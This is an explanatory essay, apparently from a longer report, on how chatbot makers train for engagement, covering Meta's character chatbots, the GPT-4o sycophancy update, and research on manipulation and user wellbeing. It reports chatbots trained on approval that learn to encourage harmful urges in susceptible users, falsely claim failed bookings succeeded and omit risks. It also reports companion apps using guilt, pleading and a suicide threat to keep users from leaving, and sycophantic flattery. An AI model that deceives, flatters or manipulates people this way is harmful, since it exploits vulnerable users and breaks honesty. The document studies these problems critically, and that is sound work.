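The loop has to keep running because older data become less useful. A reward model trained on choices collected up to September 2024 correctly predicted about 73% of annotators' choices in the latest batch of that data, but only 56% to 58% in later batches. Guessing would get 50%. Meta also trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

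### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12 highest of all versions on user traffic, but with actual users, breadth barely changed and depth fell. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those the annotators had judged, where the reward model was unreliable.

Meta's remedy was to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but their appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did very well. Version 12 differed from the others because its win rates on user and internal traffic disagreed. Its internal win rate was the only one well below 50%, so such a gap looks like a better warning than the 65% limit.

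The failure also made Meta warier of training directly on what users do. Nie and colleagues found that people often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up data scores long answers above useful questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, which teaches the model to favor flattery. Rates of positive feedback differ between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the model can score a reply by the type of conversation instead of the reply's quality. It can also credit the latest reply for a good mood the user was already in earlier in the chat.

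For these reasons, Meta kept its predictions of user behavior out of reinforcement learning. It continued to use two of them, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to rank replies for use as training examples. Ranking pushes the chatbot toward engagement less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because the chatbot learns from a fixed set of replies and isn't repeatedly rewarded for new ones that score higher. But a reply that makes the user more likely to write back within ten minutes is still more likely to become a training example.

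### What Meta did not measure

Nie and colleagues list wellbeing among the topics users discuss with the characters, but they report no measure of it, such as whether users felt more or less lonely, slept worse, or wanted to use the chatbot less. They do report "positive sentiment", which rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, but this is the share of the chatbot's own replies that sounded positive. Meta screened prompts and replies for unsafe content and had testers try to provoke bad behavior before each release. These checks can catch a dangerous sentence, but they are less suited to catching a conversation that keeps someone up until 3 a.m. when each sentence in it is harmless.

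The omission matters because engagement decided which versions counted as successes. Version 12 counted as a failure because it lowered engagement. A version that raised engagement by making it harder for lonely people to leave would have counted as a success. Meta also balanced its training sample between short and long conversations, partly to retain what it calls power users. A measure of wellbeing would be most informative for these heavy users. Nothing in the paper shows that Meta's characters harmed them. The 19.4% gain in depth could be mostly extra enjoyment, but Meta's data can't be used to determine whether it was.

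Engagement can also shape a chatbot without entering its training. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li and Nath, 2026) describes how Meta estimates the effect of a change on engagement before any user sees it. A classifier scores the new version on a fixed set of tests, and a further step converts the score into a predicted change in engagement. Li and Nath compared these predictions with 489 results from 27 live experiments on Meta's deployed assistant and concluded that they were good enough to decide which candidates to test live first. Meta has used the predictions to choose among checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) and to adjust the assistant's standing instructions. Choosing among checkpoints resembles Chai's best-of-*N* selection, except that Meta selects whole models instead of single replies.

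Other work aims at return visits instead of the next message. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that uses a user's first session to estimate the chance that she will send another message within three days. Its predictions are correct about 62% of the time. That is poor accuracy for one person, but a company can average the estimates over many conversations to compare two ways of running its chatbot. The paper checks these averages against actual seven-day retention for 43 pairs of strategies.

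### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

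In a hypothetical example, an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs-ups | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Changing from the first set of weights to the second makes training favor the flattering reply instead of the honest one, even though the company still gives more weight to quality than to approval. OpenAI does not give the actual weights in its two posts.

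Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes that decision more fully, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures.

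The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what it examines in A/B tests. Users' approval influenced training through the reward signal, and their tendency to return influenced which candidate OpenAI released. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained the model to maximize time spent. The thumbs data probably don't fully explain the sycophancy either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also among those that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

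Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, point to a longer reliance on user feedback. One person who worked on 4o told them that it had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. According to a further passage quoted in a reader's notes under the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained 4o heavily on those choices. The passage adds that early versions trained this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. If it is accurate, training on user preferences made the model more popular but not noticeably more capable.

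### What OpenAI changed afterward

In its May account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In August it said it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying what the change was, and that it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. GPT-5, released that month, was less validating, and the outside experts whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted judged it safer.

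Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* relays a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the final stages of training.

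These reports rest on leaks, some second-hand, and describe 2025. They don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's pledge, which covers time spent, not return visits. But they suggest that OpenAI remained interested in training on user feedback even after the April episode showed what could go wrong.

### When a few users reward bad advice

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a purer version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on user approval alone. Because testing this on people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical, they had other language models play the users and rate the replies. The main chatbot was a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it held conversations, received the equivalent of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs,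 and shifted toward the replies users approved of.

The harmful behavior depended on what the simulated users rewarded:

| Setting | What the user rewarded or could not see | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Could not see that the booking tool had failed | To say that the booking had succeeded |
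| Advice | Was unsure about a risky act and enjoyed it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Held a strong opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user was susceptible to them, which is unrealistic for therapy patients. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible. Each conversation included a short background description that implied, for instance, that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users while giving nearly everyone else sound advice.

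A small minority can have this effect because the chatbot doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 20 are susceptible. Giving everyone sound advice earns 905 thumbs-ups, 900 from the majority and 5 from the susceptible group. Encouraging everyone's worst impulses earns perhaps 120. Giving the majority sound advice while encouraging the worst impulses of the other 20 earns 920. Training will move toward this third policy if the chatbot can tell the groups apart. The company would see approval rise from 90.5% to 92%, which looks like a modest improvement.

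Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, with limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter conversations with bad chatbot behavior out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

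Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the problem. Chatbots with plainly harmful habits often scored about the same as before, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples improved the scores but removed little of the harm. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

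The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the simulated feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. No company is known to train on user approval alone. The chatbots were also small by current standards, though the result held for a larger, 27-billion-parameter model. However, a commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations may have far more information than a short description to help it identify susceptible users.

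Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Meta later found that actual users' thumbs-ups cluster around friendly goodbyes, which supports the view that users' approval is easy to win for the wrong reasons. Neither finding shows a chatbot singling out vulnerable people.

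### Sycophancy without an engagement target

A chatbot can become sycophantic even if its maker never looks at usage data. Most companies train their models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if the judges prefer answers that agree with a user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training the chatbot against that reward model can then make it agree with false premises more often.

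Always picking the answer with the highest reward score can turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose judges prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model then gives agreeable answers slightly higher scores. If half of a chatbot's drafts are agreeable and the company sends the highest-scoring of four, the user gets a disagreeable answer only when all four drafts are disagreeable. The chance of that is one in 16, so about 94% of the answers sent are agreeable. Real answers also differ in other ways, which would weaken the effect.

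Training can also give a chatbot a habit that the company neither rewarded nor wanted. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the chatbot's replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis. The chatbot's average emoji use still more than doubled over 120 training steps, from 0.2 to 0.48, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Chai and Meta, by contrast, named engagement as their goal and judged new versions by it. GPT-4o is an intermediate case. No public document shows that OpenAI intended the model to flatter users, and its published model guidelines discouraged flattery. But OpenAI added a training signal that favored agreeable answers, and it released the model despite its own testers' doubts because users liked it. Companies also had some warning that companionship carried risks. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy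 research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

The economic argument depends less on what a company first intended than on what it does after it discovers the problem. If sycophancy came only from careless judges and did nothing for revenue, the company would have every reason to remove it. If sycophancy also brings people back, removing it costs the company money, while much of the benefit goes to users and the people around them. The company then has a reason to keep sycophancy that arose by accident, which can do as much damage as if the company had designed it deliberately.

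### Companies that have not published their methods

Character.AI and Replika are prominent in the debate over companion chatbots, but Nie and colleagues write that the design and methods of both "remain opaque". Critics who say that either company trains its models for engagement are therefore inferring this from its business model or its characters' behavior. The inference may well be right, but Chai's and Meta's papers are not evidence for it.

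Even the companies that have published accounts of their training leave out details. OpenAI has described the general form of its reward signals and one mistake in combining them, but its posts on the episode do not list every signal or give the weights. Chai's paper mentions training the chatbot itself on new conversations only as future work. *CharacterFlywheel* covers Meta's characters only up to version 15, which Meta released in March 2025.

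## How a chatbot can hold users longer without serving them better

A company that judges a chatbot by session length or return visits treats use as evidence of value. This is often reasonable, since people tend to abandon products that do nothing for them. But the inference fails when people use a product more than they would have chosen to in advance, and a company sincerely trying to please its users can then harm them.

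In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips or may wish someone would take the bowl away, but a host who knows only that the bowl is empty will refill it either way.

### One user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do. They wrote it for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a chatbot if each reply counts as one item. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the reply on the screen, and a considered side, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The model measures her welfare by the considered side's preferences alone. It uses four numbers:

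- *v* is what an average reply is worth to her considered side while that side is still interested.
- *W* is what the time spent on a reply would be worth to her elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that her considered side wants to go on.
- *p* is the chance, after each reply, that impulse carries her on to the next one regardless.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness", the quality that makes someone reach for one more chip. A session has two parts. First she reads the replies she wants, which number 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then she keeps going until impulse releases her, which takes another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) replies on average, and each of these costs her *W*. So, as long as she uses the chatbot at all:

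net value to her = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In an example with invented figures, a reply is worth 2 to a user and the time it takes her is worth 1. At first *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, so she reads ten replies she wants and one she doesn't. The company then tries four changes.

| Version of the chatbot | Replies she wants | Replies she doesn't want | Session length | Net value to her |
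|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Harder to stop (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 0.923) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Harder to stop, but each reply is worth 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Much harder to stop (*p* = 0.923) | 10 | 12 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The first three changes all lengthen sessions from 11 replies to 14. One of them reduces the value she gets from the chatbot by a third, while the other two leave her better off. All three would look the same in an A/B test that measures session length. The fourth row is also somewhat realistic. With *p* at 0.923, a visit would leave her 2 worse off than doing something else. She can foresee this when she thinks it over, so she deletes the app. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to a user going "cold turkey".

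They also prove that if a platform raises moreishness and changes nothing else, sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from them. In the example, this happens at ten unwanted replies. Her session then lasts 20 replies, nearly twice as many as at the start, and she would be just as well off if the chatbot did not exist. The same holds when more moreish replies are also more enjoyable. Some extra moreishness can then be good for her, but a platform that maximizes session length will still raise it until she gains nothing.

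In this model, return visits are only slightly better than session length as a measure of the chatbot's value to the user. She keeps opening the app as long as the net value is above zero, so a fall from 9 to 6 would not affect retention. Her return shows that the net value is positive only if she predicts her own behavior correctly. If she believes each night that she will stop after ten replies, she may keep coming back to a chatbot that leaves her worse off every time.

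The model is limited when applied to chatbots because it leaves out habit, assuming that using the product today does not make the user want it more tomorrow. Impulse is also likely to work differently in a chatbot, because a feed can play the next video without any action from the user, while a chatbot user has to write something. A chatbot may instead prompt impulsive use through replies that end in a question or make silence feel rude. The model does not establish how large *p* is for any actual product.

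### Paying people to use their phones less

The best measurement of this kind comes from a 2020 experiment on social media use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube, but also web browsers, so it wasn't limited to social media. Participants filled in four surveys, three weeks apart.

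Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today raises demand tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. They tested for each separately.

To test for habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. If people had only been responding to the money, their use should have returned to the control group's level once the payments stopped.

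An experiment tested for self-control problems by letting a random group of participants set daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases a user who hit it could not override it immediately. Though nobody paid them to, 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and were still using them in the final weeks. People content with their screen time would have no reason to do this. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

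Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. In the model, the 22 minutes understate the problem because overuse one day increases demand the next. Permanently removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. That estimate depends on assumptions such as a straight-line relation between price and use. It also comes from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, who were guided through choosing limits as part of the surveys. The estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to look more like the American population.

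Members of the control group also underestimated how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use. The error is small, but it makes retention a weaker sign of value.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. It compares this loss with estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. These figures come from different studies and methods, so subtracting one from the other would be unreliable, but even the lowest surplus estimate is more than twice the loss from overuse.

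Overuse of 48 minutes a day adds up to nearly 17 hours over three weeks, so the estimated loss is a little under 30 cents per hour of overuse. The loss per hour is small because most of this time still has some value to the user. Someone who planned on an hour of Instagram and spent 90 minutes got something from the last half hour, just less than she would have got from sleep or a book. The 48 minutes is an average, and self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The loss estimate counts only the gap between what people do and what they would have chosen beforehand, so it leaves out harm to other people and any harm that users would not have foreseen when they made their plans.

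### What carries over to chatbots

Researchers could study chatbots with almost the same method. They could pay users of a companion app to stay away for three weeks and see whether they came back, or offer them a usage limit and see whether they wanted it. But the social media figures don't apply to chatbots. A social media user draws her friends in and may lose touch with them if she quits, while a chatbot conversation usually involves nobody else. Much assistant use is also for work. On the other hand, a chatbot can address a user by name and ask her to stay, which a feed cannot do.

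In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that makes people want to allow themselves more time is merely engaging. Both kinds raise usage figures. Researchers could apply this distinction to companion chatbots by asking users in advance whether they want the chatbot to object when they say good night, then comparing their answers with what they do when it objects.

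One trial of companion chatbots is partly comparable to the habit test. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group's daily task was to use a companion chatbot, and the other's was to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Since the last day of the study, 14 of the chatbot users (22%) had used the chatbot again, while 40 of the word-game players (62%) had played the games again. Six people were still using the chatbot when they took the survey.

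This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook anyone who tries them, but it is much weaker evidence about people who seek one out. The researchers assigned the chatbot users their task, and someone who downloads a companion app when lonely may respond quite differently. Word games are also a demanding comparison, since many people play them every day by choice. The researchers asked people whether they continued, not whether they wished they hadn't, so the survey doesn't show whether people continued out of habit or enjoyment.

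### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some users announce that they want to stop, so the end of a conversation is a good place to look for the impulse that the model describes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Between 12% and 23% of conversations contained one. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to tell a chatbot that they are leaving.

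De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, making small talk for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including guilt about leaving too soon, hints that the user would miss something, and language about physically holding the user back.

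| App | Farewells that drew a manipulative answer |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast between Flourish and the others as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behavior. But business model and training explain the rest of the ranking poorly. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest, even though Chai had published its method of training for longer conversations two years earlier. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some clingy answers may have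 come from characters whose creators wrote them as possessive lovers.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot on GPT-4 and recruited 1,161 American adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and got one of six replies at random, five of them modeled on replies from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kind of exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using such an app.

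| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in narration) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

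Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did, and none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. Promising one more thing worked by making people curious. For all five tactics, anger explained part of the increase in messages but not the increase in time, possibly because people stopped to tell the chatbot off and then left. In a review of 250 conversations where the participant had answered the manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

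The effects are small in absolute terms. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral one. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, not because they had decided to leave. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow them over days, so the results don't show whether people who stayed for one more message came back earlier or later than the rest.

Users seem ready to leave over some manipulative replies but not all, so a company's interest in retention would not be enough to remove them all without a law. People who read the arm-grabbing reply or the declaration of need were much more inclined to quit than people who read a neutral goodbye, and more likely to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. But the curiosity hook held people longest and did not increase their wish to quit. A company that tested how all six replies affected both messages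 and cancellations would drop the replies that made users want to quit and keep the hook. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on users knowing the chatbot for long.

### When the user is attached

The participants in these experiments were strangers to the chatbot, while the users critics worry about have often talked to the same character for months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that such users have two reasons to stay: they would lose a source of comfort by leaving, and a character that appears distressed makes them want to look after it. The paper predicts that a character's pleas to stay will work better on more attached users.

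That prediction has not been tested, and earlier results give it mixed support. Among people new to the chatbot, the plea that appealed most directly to care ("I exist solely for you") produced the fewest extra messages, and guilt explained none of the effects. The theory may be wrong, or people may feel no duty to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots in young adulthood. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 had these relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

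The most ordinary pattern was the follow-up question. One woman recalled that whatever she wrote, her companion "had something else to ask me." When a man told his companion that his mood had improved, a natural place to stop, it asked him to describe the feeling further. In the model's terms, ending every reply with a question is a simple way to raise *p*.

Other companions asked users for care. One repeatedly asked a woman every morning whether she really loved him. When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's feelings. Another participant said that when she was about to delete the app, her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

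In the worst case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come more from the book than from any training for engagement. The woman left anyway, and she told Chen and Hiniker that she was scared to try such a relationship again. A company that wanted to retain users would have good reason to prevent such threats.

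One woman, whose app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, said that arguments with her companion used them up quickly, and then she had to pay to make peace. An app that charges this way earns more when users argue with their companions. Her account does not show that anyone designed the arguments for this purpose. Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as "designed" to hold on to users, but they had no access to the companies. They also acknowledge that some of their 16 participants had posted publicly about their relationships and may be unusually heavy users, and that participants chose which excerpts to share. The study shows what can happen to attached users but not how often. Not everyone regretted the attachment. One man felt that his companion understood his autism in a way his family did not, and he considered the $40 he paid well spent.

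### Does the market reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a subtler way to hold users than pleading. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested several steps of the following argument and found that most of them did not hold: users like to hear that they are right, so a company that makes its chatbot more flattering should gain customers, and competition should make all chatbots steadily worse advisers.

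In one experiment, about 1,500 American adults recruited in March 2026 each made ten decisions from a set of 30, many for real money. In one decision, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. Others involved choosing investments, estimating a tax bill or rating a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

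The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The share was 77% for the extra-sycophantic version. One would expect both to push people further apart, with those inclined to be generous giving more and those inclined to be stingy giving less. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this for the ordinary chatbot.

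Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking with the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, while the extra-sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, but on questions of taste or morals, a smaller gap doesn't show that people decided better. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for some flattery and still learn from the rest, as they might with a salesman who knows his products. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others, which fits this explanation.

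Participants also liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. The choice between two OpenAI models mattered more. Participants rated GPT-4o 0.18 points less useful than the newer GPT-5.2.

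Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024. This is good evidence that companies are not competing to make their models more and more flattering, at least in first replies to questions of this kind.

This finding is weaker evidence that flattery doesn't sell. All 102 models gave more support than opposition, as they also would if every company had already found the amount of flattery customers like best. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results are consistent with this explanation, but their experiment could not test it because it had no version less sycophantic than normal.

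Other studies have found that users prefer flattery. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which people's judgments favored agreeable answers, and a study by Cheng and colleagues in which users trusted and preferred sycophantic models. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also succeeded in its A/B test, which suggests the same preference.

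Much of the conflict may come from what each study compared. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the experiment by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to be the opposite. In an invented example, users rate a blunt chatbot 3.0 out of 5, an ordinary one 3.5 and a very flattering one 3.4. They prefer the very flattering chatbot to the blunt one but not to the ordinary one, so two studies could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether people prefer flattery, depending on whether they used the blunt or the ordinary chatbot for comparison.

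The effect of flattery also depends on the task. Someone who needs a tax estimate wants the correct number and has little use for praise, but someone who has just quarreled with her sister may want to hear that she was right, and she will get no sign the next morning that the chatbot misjudged it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she went to her companion more often because it always took her side against her boyfriend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in such personal matters. Their study used three-minute conversations about set problems, which are closer to ordinary use of an assistant than to a relationship with a companion. It measured whether people wanted the same chatbot for another task, not whether they would renew a subscription.

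Flattery might also be profitable even if users don't enjoy it. In Cheng and Reshidi's theoretical model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, and a user with, say, a tax question can't tell whether it is that reliable on taxes. The company wants her to believe it is. Highly reliable sources follow their own evidence and often give answers the user didn't expect, so surprising answers can make a chatbot look expert. If she checks all answers equally often, the company does best when a weaker chatbot exaggerates. But if she mainly checks answers that surprise her, exaggerating exposes the chatbot's mistakes, which gives the company a reason to keep answers closer to what she expects.

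Suppose a user expects a tax deduction of $500 and the chatbot's honest estimate is $900. An answer of $700 is less accurate but also less likely to send her to an accountant. If she checks surprising answers often enough compared with expected ones, the company's best policy is to shift some answers toward what she already believed. A survey of what users like would miss this incentive, because it comes from her not checking answers that match her expectations. Cheng and Reshidi prove the result within their model but do not test it on users, and it depends on how people actually decide which answers to check.

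## What chatbot use does to users' wellbeing

Longer conversations harm a user only if they leave her worse off than she would have been without them. An evening with a companion app may be worse than dinner with a friend but better than lying awake feeling miserable. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect on people should be measured against what they would otherwise have been doing. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research compares chatbot use with abstaining. Many studies compare one kind of chatbot with another, or heavy users with light ones.

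### Assigned use and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

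The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, also tended to be more dependent on it.

The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot more. Suppose 50 lonely participants start at 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale and chat for 20 minutes a day, while 50 contented ones start at 30 and chat for five. If chatting makes everyone 5 points less lonely, the heavy users end at 55 and the light users at 25, so heavy users are still lonelier even though the chatbot helped everybody. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but it is harder to adjust for something that happens during the study, such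 as a breakup in the second week that makes someone lonelier and also leads her to chat more.

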